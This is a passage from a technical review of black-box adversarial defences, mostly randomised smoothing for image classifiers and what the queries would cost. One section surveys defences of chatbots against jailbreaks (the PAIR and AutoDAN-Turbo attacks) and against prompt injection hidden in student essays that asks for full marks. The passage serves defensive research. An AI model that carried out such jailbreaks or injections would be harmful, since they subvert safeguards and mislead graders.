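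The certificate from randomised smoothing does not carry over directly to text either, because a sentence has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise or $\ell_2$ distance. Researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Like accuracy under attack for images, this figure can look good simply because the attack was weak.

Attacks on chatbots are mostly jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) groups defences against jailbreaks by the access to the model they need. Some need its gradients, internal scores or reasoning traces, while others, including the framework the paper proposes, use only inputs and outputs. This second group has the same basic layout as a denoiser in front of a classifier,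 but learns from the model's outputs in other ways instead of estimating gradients.

### Learning which prompts work

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts a small guard model in front of a chatbot. A safety classifier flags requests that look dangerous, and the rest go straight to the chatbot. For each flagged request, the guard writes a replacement prompt that summarises the task, names the risky elements and explains what to refuse. The chatbot receives only this prompt. A judge scores its answer from 1 (full compliance with the harmful request) to 10 (no compliance). If the score is too low, the guard writes another prompt, with the failed attempts in its input.

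The guard learns by comparing prompts. When two prompts for the same request lead to clearly different scores, training makes the guard more likely to write the better one. Training needs gradients only for the guard, whose weights the defender owns, so the chatbot can remain a black box. Unlike a finite difference, the comparison works however different the two prompts are.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent on 320 harmful requests, before and after the defence. In both attacks, another language model repeatedly rewrites its prompts in response to the target's answers. The last column is the share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

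| Target | PAIR attack | AutoDAN-Turbo attack | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.1 → 2.2 | 10.0 → 0.9 | 97.6 → 95.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.6 → 6.3 | 29.4 → 8.4 | 98.4 → 97.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 → 1.6 | 4.1 → 2.2 | 96.8 → 93.6 |

The defence helps GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash considerably. For Claude Haiku 4.5 under the PAIR attack, the improvement is about two requests out of 320, and its score on ordinary requests fell by 3 points. The researchers left out newer models because of the cost.

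These attacks were prepared against the undefended models and then replayed against the defended ones. On four open models, the researchers also let AutoDAN-Turbo adapt to the defended system for up to 20 rounds. It succeeded on 5.6% to 11.3% of requests, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without the defence. However, the guard's training had included AutoDAN-Turbo, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it would resist an unfamiliar attack.

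The researchers trained the guard only on interactions with Qwen-7B, an open model that served as a surrogate, and then used it unchanged on the closed models. The guard transferred well, but the results do not show what a defender would gain by training on queries to GPT-5 itself.

### Searching for a detection prompt

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on that question. They protected essay-grading language models from prompt injection, in which a student hides instructions in an essay, such as a request for full marks. The defence is a prompt that asks the model whether an essay contains such instructions. The task is to find a good prompt without access to the model's weights.

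They use written criticism in place of a gradient. A language model receives the current prompt and a sample of the mistakes made with it, suggests improvements, and then rewrites the prompt. The system tests the new candidates on essays and keeps the best. An attacker improves its injections by the same method, and the two sides take turns. The method has no step size or direction, and a suggestion may not improve the prompt, so it relies heavily on testing to find better prompts.

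With GPT-4.1-mini, eight rounds raised the share of attacks detected on real student essays from 8% to 84%. The system passed 89% of honest essays. A prompt written by people detected 64% of attacks and passed 91% of honest essays.

The resulting prompt did not transfer reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 98% of attacks with it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected only 39% and GPT-4.1-nano 15%. Running the search on the target model worked much better. After four rounds, a search on Flash-Lite produced a prompt that detected 89% of attacks, compared with 21% for the prompt found with GPT-4.1-mini after four rounds. The Flash-Lite prompt passed only 81% of honest essays, while the transferred prompt passed nearly all. Even so, these results are a good reason to query the model one wants to defend rather than a surrogate of any kind.

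### Models that take both images and text

Vision-language models accept images, so one of their inputs can still be changed in small steps. Most defences of these models nevertheless assume access to their internals. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes adversarial training and fine-tuning, which change the weights, and prompt tuning, which leaves them frozen. Prompt tuning often adjusts "soft" prompts, which are vectors of numbers that replace words. These vectors are continuous, but customers cannot submit them to a service that accepts only ordinary text.

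Where a service does accept soft prompts, ZO optimisation can tune them, but high dimensionality is again a problem. *ZIP* (2025) compares true and estimated gradients for tuning prompts of 1, 8 and 64 tokens. Longer prompts improved performance with true gradients, but slowed training and worsened results with plain ZO optimisation. The method is meant to adapt models to new tasks more efficiently, and the paper does not present it as a defence.

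*Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024) works on the image instead. A small network, the Coordinator, produces a pattern the size of the image and adds it to the image before the query. Training perturbs all of the Coordinator's parameters at once in two different ways, queries the model with both results and estimates the gradient from the difference. Each estimate takes only two queries, but the researchers found that training still needed many in total, so they added a correction to speed it up. The setup resembles a zeroth-order defence, but it aims to adapt the model rather than make it resist attacks.

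Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, did build a defence for black-box vision-language models. It cleans the image with a diffusion model, rewrites the text with a language model, and appends a short defensive suffix written by a fine-tuned GPT-2. Only the suffix generator learns from the target's answers. A judge gives each answer $y$ a reward $R(y)$ of 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, and the generator $\pi$ maximises

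$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $s$ is the suffix. The second term keeps the generator close to the original GPT-2, $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$, so that it does not collapse into repeating one phrase.

A reward of 0 or 1 looks as useless for gradients as a bare class label. The expectation solves this problem, because the probability of a harmless answer changes smoothly as the generator shifts its preferences among suffixes. Reinforcement learning commonly uses the identity

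$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\phi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(s)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the generator's weights. The right-hand side needs only sampled suffixes, their rewards and gradients inside the generator. Counting labels over many noisy copies of an image turns a hard decision into a smooth score in much the same way. Both approaches also have noisy estimates when the samples are few.

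Zhao and colleagues report that the success rate of a leading attack fell by about 70% on open models and about 50% on a commercial one, Gemini 1.5 Flash. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not measure what the trained suffix adds to the two purifiers. Zhao and colleagues also assume that attackers prepare their prompts independently of the defence.

None of these works uses ZO optimisation to train an image denoiser placed in front of a vision-language model. The easiest model to start with would be one like CLIP, which can classify an image by scoring it against a list of captions. ZO-AE-DS or the last-layer method of *DeepZero* could use those scores without modification, and the smoothing certificate would still hold. A model that answers in sentences would need a judge or word probabilities to supply the score. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *DeepZero* tested a zeroth-order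 defence on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and nobody in this line of work has combined last-layer fine-tuning with the U-Net and its three losses.

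## How many queries does the defence need?

Training a zeroth-order defence on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs would take nearly 30 billion queries, even with *DeepZero*'s short training schedule. The classifier's owner can run these queries on their own hardware, but a customer has to pay for each one. The customer also pays to classify each image after training, because randomised smoothing needs a prediction for every noisy copy of the image.

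### Counting the training queries

With CGE, ZO-AE-DS needs 193 queries for each gradient estimate on CIFAR-10, 192 of them for shifted codes. The training set has 50,000 images and Zhang and colleagues trained for 600 epochs, so the shifted codes alone need

$$192 \times 50{,}000 \times 600 = 5.76 \text{ billion queries}.$$

The unshifted codes add 30 million queries, and the clean images add only 50,000 because the defender can store and reuse their predictions. The total of 5.79 billion assumes that every epoch uses the whole training set with one draw of noise per image. If training also flips or crops the images at random, the stored predictions no longer match the images, and the defender may need up to 30 million more queries.

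For *DeepZero* on the ten-class ImageNet subset, the same calculation gives

$$1{,}152 \times 38{,}472 \times 20 = 886 \text{ million queries}.$$

All images in a batch share the denoiser's weights, but each image must still go through the classifier again whenever one weight changes. The total is comparatively small because only the 20 epochs of fine-tuning needed queries. ZO-AE-DS also used 1,152 directions on this subset, so running it for 600 epochs would have taken 26.6 billion queries.

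Verma and colleagues use two-sided differences in ZO-AE-RUDS, which take roughly twice as many queries as one-sided differences. On CIFAR-10, using 384 queries per image in each of 600 epochs takes about 11.5 billion queries in total.

### What a commercial service would charge

Rekognition is Amazon's image-analysis service. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed label detection at $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month, $0.0008 for the next 4 million, $0.0006 for the next 30 million and $0.00025 after that. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, an independent list, gives a default limit of 50 label-detection calls per second. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* gives two sets of limits for the largest regions, one of which matches this figure. Most other regions have limits of 5 or 25 calls per second.

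The table applies these prices and the limit of 50 calls per second to the training runs. The last column shows the cost if AWS lifted the limit and the customer sent all the calls within one month.

| Training run | Queries | Time at 50 per second | Cost at that speed | Cost within one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AE-DS, CIFAR-10 | 5.79 billion | 3.7 years | $2.04 million | $1.46 million |
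| ZO-AE-RUDS, CIFAR-10 | 11.5 billion | 7.3 years | $4.06 million | $2.89 million |
| ZO-AE-DS, ImageNet subset, if 600 epochs | 26.6 billion | 16.9 years | $9.38 million | $6.67 million |
| *DeepZero*, ImageNet subset | 887 million | 205 days | $0.32 million | $0.24 million |

Sending the queries more slowly costs more because the volume discount resets every month. At 50 calls per second, a customer sends about 131 million images a month and pays the higher prices on the first 35 million.

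These sums are what that many queries would cost on a real service. They don't show that anyone could defend Rekognition this way, since its general-purpose labels differ from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A model that Amazon trains on the customer's own classes would be a closer match, and AWS charges $4 per hour to use one. In its pricing example, AWS assumes about 10,000 images an hour. At that speed, the queries for ZO-AE-DS would cost $2.3 million, with no volume discount.

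Google would be slower and more expensive. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 images up to 5 million a month and $1.00 per 1,000 above that. Google Cloud limits label detection to 1,800 images a minute by default. At that rate, training ZO-AE-DS would take 6.1 years and cost about $6 million. Sending up to 16 images in each request would not speed this up, because the limit applies to images.

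Oracle used a flat price of $0.25 per 1,000 images in a 2025 pricing example. At that price, the training would cost $1.45 million at any speed.

Finishing ZO-AE-DS in a month would take about 2,200 calls per second, 44 times the default limit. Customers can ask for higher limits, but Google Cloud asks for a justification for requests above its maximum quota and may refuse. Customers can also divide the calls between regions. AWS's *Improve scalability for Amazon Rekognition stateless APIs using multiple regions* demonstrates this with two regions, which gives a theoretical maximum of 100 calls per second.

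### Why the experiments were affordable

The "black box" in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was a classifier running on their own graphics card, a single Nvidia RTX A6000. The 600 epochs of ZO-AE-DS took about 12 days, so the card processed roughly 5,500 queries per second, about 110 times Rekognition's default limit.

Estimating the gradients meant passing each image through the classifier 193 times, but training was only about 29 times slower than with true gradients because a graphics card can process many shifted copies in parallel. A service that charges per image would charge for every copy, so training time on a graphics card is a poor guide to what a customer would pay.

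Verma and colleagues report a larger slowdown on a faster card, an Nvidia A100. Their zeroth-order systems took 30 to 33 minutes per epoch, compared with about 30 seconds for training with true gradients.

### Can a customer train with fewer queries?

The most obvious way to save queries is to use fewer directions. With 20 random directions instead of CGE, ZO-AE-DS needs 630 million queries, and the bill at Rekognition's default speed falls from $2.04 million to about $225,000, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 falls by half.

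Halving the code to 96 numbers would cut the training to 2.9 billion queries and the bill to about $1.03 million. The shorter code did little harm with true gradients, so it would be sensible to try it first.

The U-Net results suggest a much larger reduction in queries. Verma and colleagues report that ZO-RUDS with 20 directions certified 36.23% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, slightly more than ZO-AE-DS with CGE, using about a ninth of the queries. The standard accuracy of ZO-RUDS was 10 points lower. Because the paper has inconsistencies elsewhere, a customer should look for a replication of this result before paying for the queries.

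For *DeepZero*, the first four epochs may be enough, since they probably produced most of the improvement. They would take 177 million queries and cost about $71,000. Even that money would be wasted if the pre-trained denoiser were nearly as good without them.

### Paying for every prediction

The running costs come from randomised smoothing, so they would be the same if the customer had trained the denoiser without queries. The table shows the cost and time for one incoming image on Rekognition.

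| Noisy copies | Cost at the highest price | Cost at the lowest price | Time at 50 per second | Images per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.10 | $0.025 | 2 seconds | 43,200 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $0.25 | 20 seconds | 4,320 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $25 | 33 minutes | 43 |

A customer who classifies 1,000 images a day pays $30 a month for the undefended service. The bill rises to $2,600 with 100 copies per image and to $19,200 with 1,000. With 100,000 copies, the default limit would allow less than a twentieth of the images to be processed in time.

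A hundred copies are enough only when the vote is clear. If 12% of images remain undecided, as in the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and his co-authors, testing another 10,000 copies of each undecided image would raise the average from 100 copies per image to 1,300. The customer would also have to divide the permitted error probability between the two rounds of voting.

Certification with the usual 100,000 copies per image is too expensive for routine use, but a customer needs to do it at least once on test images to know how robust the system is. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about a billion queries, more than *DeepZero*'s training run. Certifying a random sample of 500 images would cost about $26,000, take 12 days, and estimate certified accuracy with a standard error of about two percentage points. Using 10,000 copies per image would reduce this to about $4,200 and 28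 hours, but would also reduce the largest radius that could be certified.

Whether training or running the defence takes more queries depends on how much the customer uses the service. At 100 copies per image, the running queries equal the training queries after 58 million images for ZO-AE-DS and 9 million for *DeepZero*.

### What else the service must allow

The service must return scores during training, because reconstructing them from labels would multiply the already large number of queries. ZO-AE-DS needs only the score of the class the classifier chose for the clean image, but the cosine term in Verma and colleagues' loss needs the scores of all classes. Transposit's *GCP Cloud Vision* contains a copy of Google's technical reference, which includes a setting for the maximum number of results.

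Image formats can also interfere with the queries. AWS accepts JPEG and PNG files. JPEG compression alters the pixels, and an ordinary PNG rounds them to 8 bits, so the service may receive the same image before and after a small change to one number in the code.

Finite differences also require the same image to get the same scores each time. AWS says that repeated calls to its basic image operations with the same parameters return the same result. That holds only until the model changes, and the *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* advertises continuing improvements in accuracy. An update is very likely during 3.7 years of training. It would make the stored predictions on clean images out of date and leave the denoiser partly fitted to the old classifier.

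An update after training costs less. The customer has to certify a sample again anyway, and the result will show whether the old denoiser still works well enough with the new model. To detect updates, the customer could send the same 1,000 images every day and compare the scores, for about a dollar a day. Google's interface offers a "stable" model and a "latest" one, according to Transposit, but the customer would still need to know how long the stable version stays unchanged.

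A provider can end access to a model. AWS announced in *Amazon Rekognition Image* that some features would close to new accounts from 30 April 2026, although accounts that had used them in the previous 12 months would keep access. Label detection was not affected. A customer whose defence depends on years of queries to one model would want a contractual promise that the model will remain available.

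The contract should also permit the customer to train another network on the service's outputs. The provider may mistake the training for an attack, because both involve sending many slightly different versions of an image and comparing the scores. If the provider distorts the scores for everyone to hinder such attacks, it will also spoil the customer's gradient estimates.

### Owners and contractors

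A contractor with unmetered access, by contrast, can train the defence for a CIFAR-10 classifier in 12 days on one graphics card. More cards can shorten this because the finite differences are independent of one another. *DeepZero* trained a small image classifier by ZO optimisation at a speed that rose in proportion to the number of cards. The contractor can also arrange for the model to stay fixed and return full, unrounded scores.

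The owner could reduce the computation further by calculating the gradient at the classifier's input and sending it to the contractor, who would still not see the weights. This would take one backward pass per image per epoch, or 30 million in total, instead of 5.79 billion queries.

Withholding the model's gradient protects less than it may appear to, because the contractor uses the queries to estimate it anyway. Unlimited access to scores also carries a privacy risk, since the model inversion attacks in the work that Zhang and colleagues cite exploit confidence scores. An owner worried about leaking patients' scans should therefore restrict who can send billions of queries as carefully as who can see the weights.

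Even when queries are unmetered, an organisation with many models would need a lot of training time. Defending 100 CIFAR-sized classifiers with ZO-AE-DS would occupy one card for more than three years, compared with about six weeks using true gradients for the same number of epochs.

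## Can the same protection be had without zeroth-order training?

On CIFAR-10, a defender can get better protection without zeroth-order training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ResNet-110 and certified 45.2% of images at radius 0.5 with no training queries, while ZO-AE-DS certified 35.5% after 5.79 billion training queries. A defender can also train a denoiser on public classifiers that resemble the black box, or copy the black box and train on the copy. All three approaches depend on something other than gradient estimates, such as a good generative model or a similar classifier, so zeroth-order training may still be useful to a defender who has no such resource.

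### Training on similar classifiers

Salman and colleagues treated a ResNet-110 as the black box and trained denoisers to minimise the stability loss of 14 other CIFAR-10 classifiers, including VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet networks. The defender owns these surrogates and can therefore compute gradients by backpropagation. The defender then places the trained denoiser in front of the ResNet-110, which was not used in training. The method relies on different classifiers needing much the same detail in an image.

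The table compares the certified accuracy (in per cent) of these denoisers with that of denoisers trained with full access to the classifier.

| Dataset and training | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, surrogates | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, full access | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| ImageNet, surrogates | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| ImageNet, full access | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 |

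Each entry is for the noise level that did best at that radius, so standard accuracy differs between columns. For the CIFAR-10 surrogates, it is 81% at radius 0.25, 68% at 0.5 and 21% at 0.75.

Using surrogates lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet by two points at most, but halved it on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. One reason may be that the ImageNet denoisers depended less on any classifier, since the stability loss was used only to fine-tune them. The ImageNet surrogates were also similar in architecture to the target, a ResNet-50. They were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, and the choice between them made little difference.

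On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained only on the stability loss needed all 14 surrogates to transfer well, especially at high noise levels, while a denoiser first trained on mean squared error needed only one. For ImageNet, training with one surrogate took about 45 hours on four graphics cards and required no queries.

ZO-AE-DS, which also defended a ResNet-110, had a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10 points higher than the surrogate method's at radius 0.25 and 15 points higher at 0.5. Its queries may not explain the whole gain, because its autoencoder added 8 points at radius 0.5 even when training used true gradients. A defender could put the same autoencoder behind a surrogate-trained denoiser, but neither group tested this.

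### The test on commercial services

In their test on Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai, Salman and colleagues treated the highest-scoring label from each service as its prediction. They sent 100 noisy copies of each of 100 random ImageNet validation images, mostly at $\sigma = 0.25$, with and without a denoiser.

One denoiser was trained only to minimise mean squared error. Three others were also fine-tuned, each with a different surrogate classifier (a ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or ResNet-50). On all four services, denoising gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing alone, and the fine-tuned denoisers generally did best. In a separate comparison for each surrogate and noise level, fine-tuning either helped or made little difference.

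This is good evidence that a surrogate need not share the black box's architecture, but the test used only 100 images, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The main comparison includes only the best of the three fine-tuned denoisers for each service, chosen on the same 100 images, which biases the results in the method's favour. Each service uses its own set of labels, and the paper does not explain what counted as a correct answer.

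The researchers used only 100 copies per image to save money, which capped the certified radius at 0.375. On Azure, 1,000 copies gave larger radii. At Rekognition's current highest price, the 10,000 queries for one denoiser at one noise level would cost about $10.

### Is there always a suitable surrogate?

Zhang and colleagues object that a defender may not know enough about the black box to choose a surrogate. The test on commercial services partly answers this objection, since the defenders knew nothing about the models and ordinary ResNets still helped. But they knew the services recognised objects in everyday photographs, a task for which good public classifiers are easy to find. The result is little evidence that surrogates would help protect a model that grades tissue samples or detects cracks in turbine blades.

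The CIFAR-10 results are a stronger argument against surrogates. The defender had 14 classifiers trained on the same data for the same task, which is more than most defenders could expect, but certified only half as many images at radius 0.5 as with full access.

A defender who cannot find a surrogate can still train on mean squared error, which requires only images. The defender can also make a surrogate by querying the black box and training a network to imitate its answers. Unlike finite differences, this does not depend on measuring tiny changes in the scores.

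### Copying the black box

Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, build a defence on such a copy. They assume the defender has neither the model's weights nor its training images. They borrow model stealing, a technique attackers use to reproduce a model from its outputs.

A generator first produces synthetic images that the black box classifies with high confidence. The defender then trains a ResNet-18 to give the same answers as the black box on these images. "Data-free" means only that the defender lacks the original training data. The generator still learns from a set of substitute images.

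The next component is a filter based on the wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and layers of finer detail. Adversarial perturbations mostly disturb the detail. But removing all of it would make the images hard to recognise and reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 82.58% to 31.19%, so the filter keeps the coarse version and the largest $k$ per cent of the detail coefficients.

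To choose $k$, the defender perturbs the synthetic images by attacking the copy, filters both the clean and the perturbed versions, and counts how often the black box still gives its original answer. The defender tries values up to 50 and picks the one beyond which the count hardly improves. This gave 16 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Testing all 50 values on both versions takes 100 queries per synthetic image.

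The last component is a U-Net called the regenerator, which restores some of the lost detail. Let $x$ be a synthetic image, $\bar x$ its filtered version and $\bar x'$ the filtered version of its perturbed copy. If $S$ is the copied model and $R$ the regenerator, the training loss is

$$-\cos\!\big(S(R(\bar x)),\,S(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(S(R(\bar x')),\,S(R(\bar x))\big) + \|R(\bar x)-x\|_1 + \|R(\bar x')-x\|_1 .$$

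The cosine term keeps the copy's output the same after filtering and restoration. The KL term makes the output probabilities for perturbed and clean images match. The last two terms keep the restored images close to the original. All gradients pass through the copy, so this stage doesn't query the black box.

The table shows the accuracy of an AlexNet, a fairly old image classifier, under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

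| Dataset and attacker's copy | No attack | AutoAttack, undefended | AutoAttack, filter only | AutoAttack, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-half | 82.58 → 73.77 | 11.65 | 34.02 | 50.63 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 82.58 → 73.77 | 8.55 | 21.34 | 40.56 |
| SVHN, AlexNet-half | 94.49 → 90.91 | 46.79 | 58.47 | 71.71 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 94.49 → 90.91 | 40.16 | 51.49 | 66.18 |

The KL term provides much of the protection. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the AlexNet-half attacker was 34.64%, hardly better than with the filter alone.

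These figures depend heavily on the assumptions about the attacker. Nayak and colleagues assume that attackers can only query the defended system, including its filter and regenerator, and never see its true gradients. The attackers steal a copy of the whole system, compute perturbations on the copy, and hope that these perturbations also fool the original.

Attacks are stronger when the attackers have a better copy of the model. When they used another stealing method, DFMS-HL, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 40.56% to 32.57%. Projected gradient descent, usually the weaker test, did more damage than AutoAttack, reducing accuracy to 31.72% with the original stealing method and to 24.94% with DFMS-HL. Perturbations made on a copy do harm only if they also work on the original model, and AutoAttack's apparently transferred less well.

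The defence has no certificate because it tries to remove the attacker's perturbation rather than noise added by the defender. Nayak and colleagues did not try it, but the copied model could serve as a surrogate for denoised smoothing. This would help defenders who may be unable to find a surrogate, though copying the model requires queries.

### An off-the-shelf diffusion model

Carlini and colleagues put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a classifier without training either network. The diffusion model had already learned to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, which is what denoised smoothing needs.

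The only technical difficulty is that diffusion models mix noise and image differently from randomised smoothing. At timestep $t$ of its training, a diffusion model receives

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises, so the image fades as the noise grows. Randomised smoothing leaves the image at full strength and produces $x + \delta$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the right amount of image and noise of variance $\alpha_t\sigma^2$. The variance is also right if $\alpha_t\sigma^2 = 1-\alpha_t$, or

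$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

The defender finds the timestep that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy copy, and gives the copy and the timestep to the diffusion model. For example, $\sigma = 0.25$ on pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5 on the range from −1 to 1 that these models use. The equation then gives $\alpha_t = 0.8$, so the defender multiplies the noisy copy by about 0.89. Other noise levels need only a different timestep, whereas Salman and colleagues had to train a new denoiser for each.

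Image generation usually takes hundreds of denoising steps. At each step, the model estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards it and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues instead stop after the first estimate, which is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The full process produces sharper images, but it may add false details that turn the object into something else. A single step also takes far less computation, which matters when every prediction requires many noisy copies.

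They later found that a more advanced sampler, which adds no fresh noise, works better than the single step. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it raised the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 64.0% to 73.0%, and that of a vision transformer from 71.6% to 73.1%. It runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, but the classifier only once. This suits a customer who pays for queries and owns a graphics card, though the comparison doesn't include certified accuracy.

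Single-step denoising gives much higher certified accuracy than the earlier denoisers. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, the Wide-ResNet had a standard accuracy of 83.8% and certified accuracies of 70.6%, 55.7% and 40.0% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The vision transformer, which was pretrained on a larger set of images, had a standard accuracy of 88.1% and certified accuracies of 76.7%, 63.0% and 45.3% at the same radii. On ImageNet, the large classifier BEiT had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0.

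Other groups have obtained somewhat lower figures for similar systems. Using vision transformers of about the same size on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, and Jeong and Shin (*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, 2023) certified 59.8%. Both groups used 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, which makes the certified radii slightly smaller, and they trained their classifiers differently.

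Part of the diffusion model's advantage comes from being trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several versions on CIFAR-10 and measured a classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. At $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Anyone training a denoiser by ZO optimisation could also vary the noise level, which needs no extra queries per image.

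Without the added noise and the vote, however, a diffusion model is just another input-cleaning defence with no certificate.

### Which improvements are open to a black-box defender?

The largest improvements since then come from adjusting the classifier to the denoiser. Hedayatnia and colleagues explain why this helps. If the diffusion model estimates the added noise as $\hat\epsilon$ when it was really $\epsilon$, the denoised image is

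$$\hat x = x + \sigma(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon),$$

with $\sigma$ on the diffusion model's scale. The classifier therefore sees the clean image plus a leftover error, which its training never included and which tends to grow with the noise. Fine-tuning a ResNet-110 on denoised images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% to 57.0%. Their own method looks for noise that produces especially misleading denoised images and trains on those, which brought it to 59.8%. Both methods change the classifier's weights, so a defender with only query access can use neither.

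Jeong and Shin keep the classifier unchanged and fine-tune the diffusion model. Their loss rewards correct answers and penalises the system for confidently making the same mistake on different noisy copies of an input. The method needs gradients through the classifier, so a defender who can only query the classifier can't use it unless ZO optimisation can estimate those gradients.

Their other proposal, cascading, needs only queries. The defender first takes a vote with strong noise and accepts the winner if its share is clearly above one half, and otherwise tries again with weaker noise. To certify an answer, the defender must also show that no small perturbation could make another label win an earlier vote. On ImageNet, cascading from $\sigma = 1.0$ down to 0.25 gave a standard accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 30.6% for $\sigma = 1.0$ alone. At radius 0.5 it certified 42.4%, compared with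 61.4% for $\sigma = 0.25$ alone. Cascading therefore mainly suits a defender who also wants some protection at large radii, and it may take three votes per image.

Sun and colleagues instead train a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The classifier can remain a black box and needs to return only labels, not scores. But it has to label 100 noisy copies of every training image at each of three noise levels. For CIFAR-10 that is 15 million copies, which would cost about $10,000 to label on Rekognition.

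With an unmodified classifier, the system's results hardly justify the effort. Its standard accuracy was 68.34%, and its certified accuracy was 41.28% at radius 0.5 and 19.85% at radius 1.0. Using $\sigma = 0.5$ for every image gave 73.49%, 49.46% and 28.58% respectively, and remained ahead up to radius 1.5. The better headline results come from fine-tuning the classifier as well.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the classifier unchanged. The method starts from pure noise and uses a diffusion model to build an image over many steps, mixing in a little of the real image at each step. It tracks the real image's influence on the result with a technique from differential privacy, and stops mixing once that influence reaches a preset limit, so the usual formula for the certified radius still holds.

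The method helps only when the noise is strong. In a test on 250 ImageNet images, its certified accuracy at radius zero was 44.8% at $\sigma = 1.5$ and 31.2% at $\sigma = 2.0$, compared with 38.4% and 26.8% for single-step denoising. At $\sigma = 1.0$, single-step denoising did slightly better. A version that takes five votes on every noisy copy was up to two points more accurate at the higher noise levels, but a customer would have to pay for five times as many queries.

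### The methods side by side

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The two ZO systems are the best from Zhang and colleagues and the best from Verma and colleagues. All the certified systems also need images similar to the classifier's training images, either for their own training or to train the diffusion model.

| Defence | What else the defender needs | Training queries | Classifier | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
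|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser trained on surrogates | Similar public classifiers | None | ResNet-110 | 81, 68 or 21 | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| ZO-AE-DS | Scores from a model that stays fixed | 5.8 billion | ResNet-110 | 72.2 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | Scores from a model that stays fixed | 11.5 billion | ResNet-110 | 79.9 | 61.3 | 42.9 | 23.2 |
| Diffusion model | A diffusion model for such images | None | ResNet-110 | 78.4 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 26.4 |
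| Diffusion model | A diffusion model for such images | None | Wide-ResNet | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 |
| Diffusion model | A diffusion model for such images | None | Vision transformer, extra data | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 |
| Data-free defence | Substitute images for the generator | Enough to copy the model | AlexNet | 73.8 | No certificate | No certificate | No certificate |

The four ResNet-110 rows are the fairest comparison. The diffusion model beats ZO-AE-DS by 6 to 10 points in every column. The diffusion model is about level with ZO-AE-RUDS, given that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images, so their figures have standard errors of about two points. The ZO-AE-RUDS results also come from a paper with several inconsistencies.

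Even these rows differ in more than the training signal. The diffusion model has 50 million parameters, around a hundred times as many as a typical DnCNN, and it was trained on a wide range of noise levels. A ZO-trained denoiser of the same size might do better than the existing ones. On CIFAR-10, at least, the diffusion model had no advantage in data, because it was trained only on that dataset.

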